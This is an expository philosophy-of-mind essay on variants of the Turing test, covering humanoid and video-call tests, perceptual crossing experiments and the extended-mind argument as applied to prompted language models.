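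In 2022, Francesca Ciardo, Davide De Tommaso and Agnieszka Wykowska tested whether people could tell from the timing of a robot's button presses if a person or a program controlled it. Participants did a button-pressing task beside iCub, a humanoid robot about the size of a small child. Sometimes a person in another room controlled the robot's presses, and sometimes a program did, with reaction times that varied about as much as a person's. Participants recognised human control more often than chance, but they could not reliably recognise the program. Although the robot had a body, the program passed this test just by producing a suitable spread of delays.

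In *React to This (RTT)*, Zhang, Etesam and Lim (2025) proposed a test of whether a machine can react. A judge interacts with a character for one minute without words, then says whether a person is operating it. The machine passes if most judges think so. In a first trial, 20 adults each met six characters on a large screen, including a penguin, a banana and a toilet. The researchers told them all the characters ran by themselves and asked them to find out what each could do. The participants waved, made faces, threw punches and tried to peel the banana. They started 1,111 of the 1,169 interactions the researchers counted.

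People secretly operated all six characters, so the trial tested the proposed rule rather than any AI. Only 8 of the 20 participants suspected a human operator behind even one character. Four people suspected one behind the most convincing character, a human figure, and nobody suspected one behind the banana or the toilet. Under the proposed rule, the human operators would have failed. The result is less surprising given that the researchers had told participants to expect machines, and the researchers plan to mix human and machine operators in future. Still, real people can fail this rule so badly that researchers need human scores for comparison before they can interpret a machine's score.

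### The robot at the reception desk

Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025), in *AI or Human?*, made that comparison with IVO, a two-armed robot at a laboratory in Barcelona. A language model (GPT-4o-mini) chose what the robot said and when it acted for half of the 34 participants, and a human operator did so for the rest. Each participant did two tasks, asking the robot for information about a university building and deciding whether to hand it a package. They did each task once with the robot standing still and once with it moving about. They gave a verdict after each of the four interactions, for a total of 136.

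| Who was operating the robot | Participants said AI | Participants said human |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 53 | 15 |
| Human | 50 | 18 |

Participants were right 71 times (52 per cent), which is no better than guessing. They said "AI" in about three quarters of the interactions, whether a human or an AI was operating the robot.

Here too, whether the AI passed depends on the pass mark. It convinced participants that it was human in 22 per cent of its interactions, so it fails by the 30 per cent rule from 2014. The human operators would also fail by that rule, since they convinced participants in only 26 per cent of theirs. If the standard is that people cannot tell the two apart, the AI passes. That result needs some caution, because each participant met only one kind of operator. The 136 verdicts therefore come from 34 encounters, and someone who was wrong about the first interaction was probably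 wrong about the next three.

The human operators may have seemed mechanical because they were told to answer only from a document about the building. A synthetic voice read out what they typed. The AI waited about 0.3 seconds per character so that it would seem to be typing. Participants complained about slow replies from both.

The robot's body added very little to this test. The same software moved it in both conditions, so participants could learn nothing about who was in charge from watching its arm. Hriscu and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between the tasks, or between the moving and the stationary robot. The test was in effect a typed conversation delivered through a robot, so we can learn something about conversation from the result but hardly anything about action.

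### A face on a video call

The most recent of these tests used a system with a face and a voice but no body. According to *Griffin*, an announcement of 1 October 2026 by the San Francisco company Tavus, 48 per cent of people who had a one-minute video call with its new system believed that they had talked to a real person. The Chinese journalist 张 (2026), in *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真*, reports that this was 26 of 54 callers. The figure for the company's previous system was 2.4 per cent.

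In older systems, one program turns speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and other programs produce a voice and a face, and each step adds a delay. Griffin continuously takes in the caller's audio and video, even while it talks, and decides several times within a few seconds whether to speak, nod along, interrupt or wait. It generates its video from a single photograph.

The jump from about 2 to 48 per cent is far too large to be luck, even though with a sample of 54 the true figure could be anywhere between about 35 and 61 per cent. The company has clearly removed many of the signs people used to recognise an artificial face. But the 48 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how often callers would take a real person for human. In Barcelona, people took real human operators for human only about a quarter of the time. They would presumably do so far more often on a video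 call, and if real people scored 95 per cent on the same calls, callers could still tell the difference quite well.

Tavus says that the callers did not know what they were talking to, so they were more like ELIZA's users than like Turing's interrogators, who are trying to spot a machine. A minute is also very short. Tavus nevertheless announced that Griffin was the first model to pass "the real-time, video Turing test". 张 describes the rule for passing as fooling a considerable proportion of people in a short time, without a specific figure, which is about as vague as the rule for Turing's jury in 1952.

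The video call tests much of what Turing wanted to leave out when he dismissed the idea of dressing a thinking machine in artificial skin. It tests more than looks, since expressions and timing are arguably part of how people understand one another. Griffin can perhaps comment on a mug that a caller holds up, which gives it more contact with the world than a text-only pen-pal has, but it can't pick up or fetch anything.

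### Beavers and squirrels

In 2023, Anthony Zador and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, proposed an embodied Turing test that leaves out conversation. To pass, an artificial animal has to deal with its surroundings as skilfully as the living one. They suggested testing an artificial beaver on building a dam and an artificial squirrel on jumping through trees. They reasoned that language came late in evolution and rests on abilities to perceive and move that animals developed over hundreds of millions of years. They also thought AI was much further behind in these abilities than in language or games.

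Engineers have since built machines that match living creatures at some individual skills. Later in 2023, an autonomous drone called Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions flying drones by remote control. But its designers had not trained it to carry on after a crash, as human pilots can. A swallow flies well and also finds food, avoids cats and builds a nest in a barn it has never seen before. The embodied test requires this whole range of behaviour in an unfamiliar place, so a machine that excels at only one skill, however difficult, is not close to passing.

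The proposal avoids some of the trouble with human judges, because people can check whether a dam holds water without having to decide whether anything seems human. It also allows for degrees of success, which Hayes and Ford had found missing from the imitation game. But it measures skill, and someone who thinks that a conversation can go well without any understanding may think the same about building a dam.

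### What harder tests leave open

Requiring a machine to have a body can make passing a test stronger evidence, because fewer unthinking machines will pass. How much stronger depends on what the body has to do. A robot that could live with a family for years, cook in their kitchen and find their lost keys would be far better evidence of understanding than a typed conversation. iCub also has a body, but its button presses are much weaker evidence.

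Harder tests do not restore the pass-fail line. Somebody still has to decide how long T3 lasts, who judges it and how many mistakes are too many. Stricter versions also exclude more things that think, since a person with severe paralysis has a mind but could not do most of what T3 requires. Block's look-up table also remains a possible counterexample. Critics who accept T3 may still want more. Some enactivists, for example, would object that a robot's body is not alive.

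Harnad says that being able to pass T3 "surely isn't an operational definition of having a mind". For him, meaning something involves more than connecting words with things, because it feels like something to say a thing and mean it. A robot could fetch every object it named and we would still not know whether it felt anything. We would not know even if the robot passed T4. Harnad thinks that any explanation of how a system does what it does, including a complete explanation of the brain, would be equally compatible with the system feeling something or feeling nothing.

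Harnad therefore thinks the Total Turing Test (T3) repairs the Turing test as a test of grounding, but not as a test of whether the candidate feels anything. He doesn't think this calls for another test, because we manage without proof that other people feel.

Harnad illustrates this by supposing that a brain scan reveals Searle to have been a robot all his life. Searle has passed T3 for decades, as a professor, relative and friend, and has now failed T4. Harnad asks whether we would conclude that Searle had never meant a word he said, and whether his family would let scientists take him apart to see how he works. Most people would surely hesitate, which shows how much weight we give to a shared life, though they could be mistaken to do so.

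Harnad has since given a reason to think that it could be. Until recently, people had never met anything else that could hold a conversation, so evolution gave us no "cheater protections" against machines that can. Yet he is as confident that language models do not feel as he is that people do, and he says this confidence comes from empathy, not argument. But empathy is the faculty that he thinks is unprepared for such machines, an objection that the language model Claude generated in the same exchange. A robot that passed T3 would make this problem worse, because it would flinch, smile and hold its head like someone with a headache, whether or not it felt anything.

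## Recognising another person by touch alone: the perceptual crossing experiment

In the tests with robots and artificial faces, one person met something and judged it. In the perceptual crossing experiment, two people look for each other at the same time, without seeing, hearing or saying anything. Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart reported it in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment* (2009). Some enactivists take its results to show that recognising another person can be something two people do together rather than separately. If so, it may be a mistake to look for recognition in the interrogator's judgement alone, as the imitation game does.

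### Two people on a line

*Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* (Lenay and Stewart, 2012) describes the set-up. The two participants sit blindfolded in separate rooms. Each has one hand on a computer mouse and a finger of the other hand on a small pad of pins, like those in a Braille display. Moving the mouse left or right moves a 4-pixel-wide cursor along a 600-pixel line whose ends join to make a circle. The pins rise when the cursor overlaps an object and drop when the overlap ends. Participants feel nothing else, and every object feels the same.

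Each participant can meet three objects, all as wide as the cursor:

- The partner's cursor. When the two cursors meet, both people feel it.
- A copy of the partner's cursor, which always stays 50 pixels to the right of the real one and so makes exactly the same movements. Only the person who touches the copy feels anything.
- A fixed object, which the partner cannot feel. The partner has another one elsewhere on the line.

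*Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* (2022) compares meeting the partner to eye contact, and meeting the copy to looking at someone who is looking away. Participants know there is a fixed object, a moving object and a partner, but not that the moving object copies the partner. They have to click the mouse whenever they think they have met their partner.

Ten pairs took part. Lenay and Stewart sorted the clicks by what the participant had touched in the two seconds before:

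| Object | Share of contacts | Share of clicks | Clicks relative to contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 52% | 66% | 1.26 |
| Copy | 15% | 23% | 1.51 |
| Fixed object | 33% | 11% | 0.33 |

The last column is the share of clicks divided by the share of contacts. If people had clicked after contacts chosen at random, all three figures would be about 1. The low figure for the fixed object shows that people seldom mistook it for their partner. But a contact with the copy was at least as likely to lead to a click as a contact with the partner.

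Two thirds of the clicks were nevertheless correct, because people touched their partner more than three times as often as the copy. Of the clicks on something that moved, about 74 per cent were on the partner. Someone who clicked at random after touching moving things would have clicked on the partner about 78 per cent of the time.

### Why partners keep meeting

People exploring the line tend to turn back when they feel something, to cross it again. Suppose Ann and Ben both do this. If Ann crosses Ben's cursor, both of them feel it and turn back, so they soon cross again. If she crosses Ben's copy, Ben is 50 pixels away and feels nothing. Ann turns back, but Ben carries on searching and the copy moves with him. Ann can also turn back and cross a fixed object again, but she can work out what it is because it is always in the same place.

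Lenay and Stewart found that people were most likely to click after many contacts with something whose position they could not determine. This is a sensible rule because a partner is unpredictable but stays nearby, while the copy usually moves away. It fails if, for example, Ben is going back and forth over his own fixed object. His copy then goes back and forth too, and if Ann is in the right place she will probably click on it.

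In a second experiment, Lenay and Stewart gave each object its own sound and asked 20 people afterwards which sound belonged to which object. By the fourth two-minute session, 85 per cent matched all three correctly. So people can learn to identify their partner if something distinguishes the partner from the other objects. However, they may have done so just by noticing which of the two moving sounds they heard more often.

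### Agents with a few neurons

Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka reproduced the main result with simulated agents in *Sensitivity to social contingency or stability of interaction?* (2007), a report they published as a journal article the next year. Each agent was a small artificial neural network that received touch signals and moved a cursor left or right. Its strategy came from an evolutionary algorithm, not a programmer. The algorithm started with random networks, then repeatedly kept the ones that stayed closest to their partners and changed them slightly.

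The first agents to evolve stopped at whatever they touched. This works if two agents happen to meet each other before touching anything else, but otherwise they never meet. The agents began to go back and forth as people do only when the researchers added a short delay between touching something and feeling it.

The agents quickly evolved to avoid the copy. They had more trouble with the fixed object, which people recognise easily. Two agents that keep turning back at the same time meet repeatedly in the same place, so each meeting feels much like crossing a fixed object. The agents told the two apart by how long a contact lasted. Two cursors moving in opposite directions at the same speed pass each other in half the time one takes to pass a stationary object, so a partner feels smaller. The agents could therefore mistake a fixed object for a partner if the researchers made it small enough.

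Di Paolo and colleagues based another simulation on a 1985 experiment by psychologists Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen. Two-month-old babies interacted with their mothers over a live video link, but became distressed when they saw a recording of their mothers from an earlier exchange. In the simulation, one agent had to keep crossing a live partner but avoid a recording of that partner's movements. It succeeded without any special ability to detect whether the partner was responding. A live partner made up for small errors of timing, so the pair stayed together, but a recording could not adjust, so the agent drifted away from it. Babies may not do the same, but the simulation shows that their behaviour is weaker evidence of a special ability than it seems.

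Later simulations also suggest that the effect does not depend on a single network design. In *The Dynamics of Social Interaction Among Evolved Model Agents*, Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo (2023) found 26 different small networks that performed the task reliably. In *Wanting to be Understood* (2025), agents rewarded both for influencing their partner and for being open to influence spent much more time together than agents given only one of these rewards.

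### Playing as a team

In the original experiment, people found each other but hardly knew when they had. Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014), in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*, suspected that this was because nobody had asked them to cooperate. They told 17 pairs to play as teams and help each other. Each pair played 15 one-minute rounds, with a vibrating motor in place of the pins. Each player could click only once per round, and the team gained a point for a correct click and lost one for a wrong click. Players did not learn their scores until the study was over.

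| Object | Contacts | Clicks | Chance of a click per contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 28,996 | 338 | 1.17% |
| Copy | 5,046 | 33 | 0.65% |
| Fixed object | 5,621 | 11 | 0.20% |

The chances are low because players made about 78 contacts a minute and had only one click. But this time a contact with the partner was nearly twice as likely to lead to a click as a contact with the copy, so players could to some extent tell them apart. Much of their accuracy still came from meeting the partner often, since clicks after randomly chosen contacts would have been correct 73 per cent of the time, and the players' clicks were correct 88 per cent of the time. It is also not certain that cooperation made the difference, because having one click and a penalty for wasting it also gave players a reason to wait until they were sure.

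After each click, players rated how clearly they experienced their partner's presence, from 1 (no experience) to 4 (a clear experience). The average was 3.11 when both players clicked correctly in the same round, 2.75 when only one did, and 2.89 for wrong clicks. So when only one player clicked correctly, that player's experience was on average no clearer than that of players who clicked wrongly. One player wrote after the first round that the partner "seemed to know it's me".

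The difference between joint successes and wrong clicks was not quite significant until Froese and colleagues left out one player. This player made 11 clicks, all correct, but always reported no experience of the partner.

Both players succeeded in 131 of the 255 rounds, compared with about 112 expected if each had succeeded or failed independently at the same overall rate. Some of the excess may be because some pairs were better than others. But players also took turns more before joint successes, with one moving while the other kept still.

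Froese, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues (2020), in *The Feeling Is Mutual*, repeated the experiment with ten new pairs in Mexico City. Players reported a clear experience with 44 per cent of correct clicks when their partner was also right, 20 per cent of correct clicks when their partner was not, and 16 per cent of wrong clicks. Hermans and colleagues found the same pattern in a shorter study of adolescents. Froese and colleagues also looked for signs that two players can share a single experience. They expected players to report clearer experiences when both clicked within three seconds of each other, but found no clear direct link.

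In *Dancing together in virtual space*, Wagemann, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to describe what the task was like. One wrote of very intensive contact, "like leading and being led at the same time". Such descriptions show that a vibration in the hand can feel like close contact with another person, but not whether another person has to be there for it to feel that way.

### A recording that passes for a person

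In a variation closer to Turing's game, Barone, Bedia and Gomila (2020), in *A Minimal Turing Test*, had 70 people move a cursor along a line and hear a sound whenever it crossed something. In each round the other cursor belonged to a live person, a recording of a person, or a program that moved regularly from side to side. Participants then answered "person" or "machine". They answered "person" in 59 per cent of rounds with a live person and 68 per cent of rounds with a recording. When they could also see the cursors, the figures were 70 and 72 per cent.

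The recording did slightly better than living people, although it responded to nothing. It was much simpler than Block's look-up table, which gives different replies to different remarks. Participants seem to have judged as spectators, answering "machine" if the movement was regular and "person" if it was not. Their mistake was understandable, since a person had made the recorded movements and the instructions did not mention recordings.

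In a second study, Barone and colleagues told 48 people that the other cursor would be either live or recorded. With sound alone, they did no better than chance. When they could see the cursors, they recognised the live partner 73 per cent of the time but still did no better than chance with the recording. Barone and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which 4 of 10 pairs learned to tell live partners from recorded ones by touch. Those pairs needed tens of rounds, during which they developed a way of taking turns and signalling.

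### Participatory sense-making

The enactivists Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo (who also worked on the simulated agents) had proposed a theory in 2007 that fits many of these results. Their theory of participatory sense-making extends the enactive idea of sense-making from one living being to two. Each affects how the other makes sense of things, and together they create meanings that neither could create alone. For example, holding out a cup becomes an act of giving only if someone else takes the cup.

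An interaction can also develop in a way that neither person intends. Two people who meet in a corridor may keep stepping to the same side, though both want to get past. But in the perceptual crossing experiment, the interaction helps the participants. Neither person can reliably tell their partner from the copy, but their searching keeps bringing them back together.

In 2010, De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Shaun Gallagher argued that interaction can sometimes be part of social cognition, not just something that affects it. Froese and colleagues think their team experiment supports this.

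### Cause or part

According to *Embodied Dyadic Interaction Increases Complexity of Neural Dynamics* (2019), most researchers take the more moderate view that interaction affects people's minds only from outside, for instance by giving them information. In the car comparison, interaction would be fuel rather than part of the motor. The philosophers Mitchell Herschbach, John Michael and Søren Overgaard criticised the enactivist reading of the original experiment along these lines. In Froese and colleagues' summary, the interaction guided people to each other but may have remained completely external to their minds. A device that clicked at random times would have produced much the same result.

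That last claim is a little too strong, because people avoided clicking on the fixed object. But it is right about the partner and the copy, the two objects that matter here.

The two sides may partly be talking about different things. A tennis rally consists of both players' shots, so neither player can have one alone. But when a player judges that a ball was out, the judgement belongs to that player, even though it took a rally to produce the ball. Finding each other on the line is like the rally, and clicking is like the judgement. The original experiment shows that participants find each other jointly, but not that they make the judgement jointly.

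The team experiment was meant to fill this gap, since the players' judgements and experiences correlated with what both players did. But the moderate view also predicts this correlation. When two players take turns smoothly, each gets better evidence that somebody is there, so both are more likely to click correctly and feel sure. The results don't require the interaction to be part of either player's experience.

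Some results are awkward for enactivists. In Mexico City, players reported a clear or almost clear experience of their partner with 48 of 85 wrong clicks, so people can have this experience even when they have picked out the wrong object. The unusual player in the team experiment cooperated very well but reported no such experience. An enactivist can answer that a mistaken experience may be made of different things from a genuine one, even if the two feel alike. That is possible, but these experiments give no independent reason to believe it.

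### The interrogator's verdict

If recognition belongs to the interaction, an interrogator who judges one hidden witness to be human, or intelligent, seems to be crediting the witness with something that arose between the two of them. It is sensible to read scores with this in mind. LLaMa's share of wins, for example, depended heavily on which group of interrogators it faced, so it is not a measure of LLaMa alone.

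The interrogator's verdict can still be right or wrong about the witness. In the perceptual crossing experiment, researchers can call a click correct only because the set-up determines which object is the partner, however the two people interact. Similarly, whether a witness is a machine is a fact about the witness, even if it takes a conversation to find out. Turing's game also lets the interrogator interact with the witnesses.

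The simulated agents make it harder still to leave the witness out. Enactivists use them to argue that finding a partner requires no special ability to recognise people. But if networks of a few neurons can find each other, doing so is hardly evidence of a mind. On the line, a partner differs from a copy because it responds, which a very simple program can also do. Participatory sense-making requires participants who make sense of things, and few people would say that these agents do. Enactivists therefore need a difference between a pair of people and a pair of agents beyond how they move on the line, and at least part of it has to lie in the people themselves.

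## Otto's notebook: where the thing being tested begins and ends

The perceptual crossing experiment made it hard to say how much each person contributed to finding the other. A similar difficulty arises for a single witness in the imitation game. X could be a person with a phone, and Y could be a language model with a page of instructions and a search engine, but the interrogator judges each as one self-contained thing. On the extended claim, some of these extras can be part of whatever is doing the thinking, while on the embedded claim they only help it.

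### Inga and Otto

Clark and Chalmers start with the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. A player can imagine a shape turning or press a button that turns it on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that a quarter turn takes about a second in the head but only about 0.3 seconds with the button, including the time to choose the button. They also found that players often press it to check whether a shape will fit, not just to position it.

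Clark and Chalmers conclude that turning the shape on the screen can be part of the player's thinking. They base this on whether we would readily call the same process cognitive if it happened in the head, a test philosophers now call the parity principle.

Their best-known example applies the same idea to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere and writes down whatever he learns in it. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in the notebook, and walks to 53rd Street.

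We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, and Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened his notebook. They reject the view that he believed only that the notebook contained the address, because the notebook would then have to come into the explanation of nearly everything he does. They think that would be as pointless as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory. They also imagine a twin of Otto's, identical to him from the skin inwards, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks there instead. If the two men have different beliefs about the museum, the difference is in their notebooks.

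Not everything a person can look up counts. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case:

- When the notebook is relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted it at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the fourth condition, that the person consciously endorsed the information in the past, is necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing. A guidebook that someone consults once would not count as part of that person's mind, and in 1998 they thought the internet would probably fail several of the conditions. A husband or wife who remembers names for a forgetful partner might meet them. They accept that there may be no definite answer in intermediate cases, so their account does not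 replace the skin with another sharp boundary for the mind.

One objection is that Otto has to read his notebook, while Inga just remembers. Clark and Chalmers answer that calling the reading perception assumes that the notebook is outside the system that does the remembering, which is the point in dispute. That is fair, but calling the reading a flow of information within the system assumes the opposite.

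### A cockpit that remembers

Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* describes how airline pilots prepare to land. An airliner has to slow down, but if it flies too slowly for the shape of its wings, it stalls. The pilots therefore extend panels from the wings in stages. Each stage has its own minimum speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight.

On the MD-80, a mid-sized jet, one pilot reads the weight from a display, say 121,600 pounds, and opens a booklet at the card for 122,000. The card gives a minimum of 227 knots with nothing extended, 177 at the next stage, and lower speeds for later stages, down to a landing speed of 128. Both pilots then slide markers called speed bugs to four of these speeds on the rims of their airspeed dials. Later, when they are much busier, neither has to recall a number, because the pilot who is flying can call for the next setting when the needle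 approaches a marker. Another marker, about ten knots wide, shows the target speed for landing. If the needle points at any part of it, the pilot can see that the aircraft is within five knots of the target without doing any subtraction.

The markers give pilots the easier job of comparing positions on a dial, but leave their memories no better than before. Hutchins therefore rejects the common description of the markers as memory aids, writing that "speed bugs do not help pilots remember speeds". He says that the cockpit as a whole, including the pilots, remembers the speeds. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh make the principle general: parts belong to the same cognitive process because of how they work together, not because they are in the same place.

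A defender of the embedded claim can accept everything in this description except the conclusion that the cockpit remembers. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, gives the example of someone looking for a friend in a room with no other living thing in it. This person only has to look for signs of life, not compare everything in sight with a memory of the friend. The absence of other living things makes the task easier, but it would be odd to call that absence part of the thinking.

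Rupert prefers the embedded claim because he thinks it explains the same cases while changing less of what we already believe about minds. He also warns against inferring that surroundings are part of thinking just because we can't understand thinking without them. We can't fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

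The disagreement affects how a test should be designed. A captain examined orally on landing speeds, without the cards or the dial, may do badly and still land safely that afternoon. The examiner has to decide whether to test the captain alone or the captain in the cockpit. Anyone who runs an imitation game has to make the same decision about the witnesses.

### The same witness three times

Suppose a woman called Nadia is the human witness in three rounds. In each, the interrogator asks what she ate on her last birthday and why the sky turns red at sunset. In the first round she answers alone. She has forgotten the meal and says something vague about dust. In the second she checks the diary she has kept for years and finds that she ate mushroom risotto. In the third she types both questions into a chatbot and copies out its replies, an excellent explanation of sunsets and an invented dinner.

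The right verdict is always "human", because Nadia is human whatever she has on her desk. But an interrogator who reads the polished paragraph on sunsets may well decide that she is the machine. The other witness then wins the round, even though the interrogator correctly spotted that a machine wrote the words. Jones and Bergen blocked pasting in their chat window, which would have slowed Nadia down, but she could still have retyped the replies.

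Whether the answers are *hers* is a separate question. If she relies on the diary as Otto relies on his notebook, Clark and Chalmers would say that she remembered the risotto. If she opened it only for the game, it is more like the guidebook. The chatbot does not qualify as her memory, because she had never accepted its explanation of sunsets before and has no reason to trust what it says about her birthday.

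It is easier for a process to satisfy the parity principle than for a belief to meet the four conditions. If the process that produced the explanation of sunsets had happened in Nadia's head, we would certainly call it thinking. So under the principle, the chatbot's work seems to be part of her thinking, a result that critics call cognitive bloat. Clark and Chalmers can reply that they require a reliable connection, and that using a chatbot once is not enough. But if Nadia used one all day, as some people do, the extended claim might imply that explanations she could not follow were her own. Otto presumably understands every line in his notebook, which seems to be part of what makes his case convincing.

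Noller applies all four claims to the use of language models. The models learn from text that is embedded in social life, people extend their thinking and acting with them, and models and people make sense of things together in dialogue. But Noller adds that the models take part only through words, without the senses and movements that the embodied claim emphasises. Unlike a notebook, they respond to the user, and the companies that build them may have aims that conflict with the user's. Otto can reasonably trust entries automatically when he wrote them himself. If he trusted a chatbot the same way, a company's interests might shape what he believes and does.

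Noller also calls Turing's test "inherently enactive and relational", because it assesses whether a machine can take part in a conversation. The test is relational but not enactive in Thompson's sense, since the witness's score does not depend on whether the witness is a being that keeps itself going. Noller's account also fits Nadia better than the machine in the game. Nobody was using GPT-4.5 to think when it played against Jones and Bergen's human witnesses. If the model was only extending someone's thinking, the best candidates are the people who wrote its instructions, and they were not in the conversation.

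### Who gets the credit for a prompted model

People wrote the persona prompt that doubled GPT-4.5's share of wins, and they chose it after comparing several. Even the shorter prompt was a kind of notebook, containing recent news and facts that the human witnesses would know, such as how much Prolific was paying them or which psychology courses the university was offering.

In 2025 Jones and Bergen called the question of whether to credit the model or its prompt "a distinction without a difference". They dropped that phrase from the 2026 paper but still argue that the prompt does not undermine the result. Every AI system, including ELIZA, needs some instructions. Without a prompt, a model would lose for a trivial reason, such as admitting that it was an AI. Engineers could also, in principle, train a model to behave the same way without a prompt, and Jones and Bergen think this would not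 change the conclusion.

The point about training is in effect a parity argument. If it does not matter whether the museum's address is in Otto's brain or on paper, it should not matter whether the persona is in the model's trained parameters or in a text it reads first. This is a good answer if the question is whether the whole system can pass for a person.

This answer is worse for someone who wants to know what the model can do by itself. Suppose a coach tells a nervous job candidate to talk less and ask more questions, and the candidate starts to do well in interviews. The candidate can now do well, whether the advice is on a card or has become a habit, but the coach worked out what interviewers like. Similarly, training the persona into GPT-4.5 would not make GPT-4.5 its source.

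Jones and Bergen partly accept this. In 2026 they called the models' failures without the persona "nevertheless significant", because those failures suggest that even very capable models cannot easily work out for themselves which behaviour will seem human. They added that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play the same character.

There is no general way to divide credit for the success between the model and the prompt, because the prompt's effect depends on the model. The same persona helped GPT-4.5 more than it helped LLaMa, and ELIZA could not have used it. The score is for the model and prompt together, and Jones and Bergen label their results that way, though headlines usually mention only the model.

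### Search engines and saved notes

Many language models can now search the web, and some can save notes in one conversation and read them in a later one. Otto's four conditions give different results for web search and saved notes. In the table, a model "accepts" information if it uses the information in its replies without checking it. This definition leaves open whether a model can believe anything.

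| Resource | Consulted whenever relevant | Easy to get at | Automatically accepted | Accepted in the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's notebook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model's persona prompt | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No, other people wrote it |
| A model's web search | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Notes the model saved earlier | Depends on the design | Yes | Mostly | Arguably |

Web search resembles the guidebook, while saved notes are much closer to Otto's notebook. A forgetful machine might fail Harnad's test of a lifetime's correspondence. If its designers gave it a file of notes, critics might complain that the machine itself was not remembering. Clark and Chalmers could answer that we should not say this about Otto either.

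The persona prompt is like a notebook that somebody else filled in. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe a new entry if someone had tampered with his notebook, and they give no general answer. He would believe it by their first three conditions but not by the fourth. The fourth condition, which they were least sure about, is therefore the most important for a prompted model.

Anyone who doubts the extended claim about people can fall back on the ordinary view that a person ends at the skin. A language model has no such obvious boundary, since its parameters, its prompt, the conversation so far, its saved notes and its search engine may all be on different computers. The organisers of a test therefore have to say which of these they are testing. They can exclude the search engine, as an examiner can ban calculators, but that decides what the test measures without showing where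 the model ends.

Rules about what a witness may use can be harsh when the witness is a person. Without his notebook, Otto may be unable to say what he did yesterday, and an interrogator might take him for a badly made program. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person.

### Connected to a thinker, or part of one

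The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that connecting something to a thinker does not make it part of the thinking. Wheeler (2010), in *In Defense of Extended Functionalism*, accepts this, although he defends the extended claim. He adds that this holds even if the person could not have done the task without the thing. A diver, for instance, could not think for long without the air in the tank, but the air is not part of the diver's thinking. Similarly, the machines in Jones and Bergen's experiments might have been recognized as machines without the pauses before their replies, but the pauses were not part of the models' thinking.

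The objection succeeds against anyone who argues from the connection alone, but Clark and Chalmers also argue from the job the notebook does. It stores an address that Otto uses to find the museum, as Inga uses her memory, whereas the air in a diver's tank stores no information for the diver. Critics therefore have to show that the notebook does not do the same job as memory.

Adams and Aizawa also argue that a process as distinctive as thinking probably depends on equally distinctive processes at a lower level. They allow that other materials could support thinking in principle, but they expect that in fact only neurons do. Wheeler replies that humans and fruit flies both have enzymes that break down alcohol, but these differ in structure and use different chemical reactions. A distinctive job can therefore be done by more than one kind of mechanism. This refutes the general principle, but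 it doesn't show that a notebook is one of the mechanisms of human memory.

Rupert points to differences between human memory and a notebook. For example, people remember a pair of words better if they have made up their own link between them, but a notebook keeps any pair equally well. Wheeler (2011), in *In Search of Clarity about Parity*, adds that people recall the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, but he argues that such details should not set the standard for what counts as cognitive. He thinks we should first work out what makes something cognitive, regardless of where it is, and then see whether brains, notebooks or both together meet that standard. He compares this to equality before the law, where the way one citizen was treated does not by itself set the standard for treating another.

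Philosophers have not agreed on such a standard, however. Clark relies on our rough sense of what counts as cognition, and suspects that the mechanisms behind cognition are too varied for a single theory. Wheeler thinks this rough sense is biased, because most people already assume that thinking goes on inside the skin. He agrees with Adams and Aizawa that the claim that cognition can extend beyond the skin needs a theory of what makes something cognitive, though he does not provide one in that paper.

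### The screen and the notebook

The argument that Otto's notebook is part of his mind also supports Turing against critics who object to what a machine is made of. Wheeler traces this to functionalism, which usually defines a mental state by its relations to sensory input, behaviour and other mental states. Wheeler's version refers only to the inputs, outputs and other states of a *system*, and does not assume that the system ends at the body. Functionalism already allowed robots and Martians to have minds, and this version also allows a belief to be stored in a notebook.

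Clark described the parity principle in 2008 as "a kind of veil of metabolic ignorance". He wanted people to ask how they would classify a way of storing or transforming information if they found it in a living body. Turing hid the witnesses for a similar reason.

But Turing's screen hides more than Clark's veil does. To apply the parity principle to Otto, we have to know how often he consults his notebook and whether he trusts it. An interrogator who sees only his typed answers cannot tell him from someone who hears the address through an earpiece. The principle therefore supports Turing's decision to ignore what the witness is made of, but not the stronger view that good answers are enough.

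The dispute about memory also affects how we judge a machine. French's questions about dry leaves and invented names test for details of human thinking like those in Rupert's evidence about pairs of words. If such details are essential to thinking, Otto's notebook is not part of his memory, and a language model that rates words a little differently from people has failed at something important. Otherwise, the notebook may qualify, and the model's odd ratings matter much less. Wheeler reports that the philosopher Mark Rowlands thinks the argument over memory is deadlocked because both sides conduct it in functionalist terms.

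A critic who counts the notebook as part of Otto's mind but denies that the machine thinks needs some other difference between Otto and the machine. One candidate is that Otto is a living person who uses the notebook. Enactivists can appeal to this because they reject functionalism, but they would also reject the argument for counting the notebook as part of his mind.

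## Language models and the claim that only living beings make sense of things

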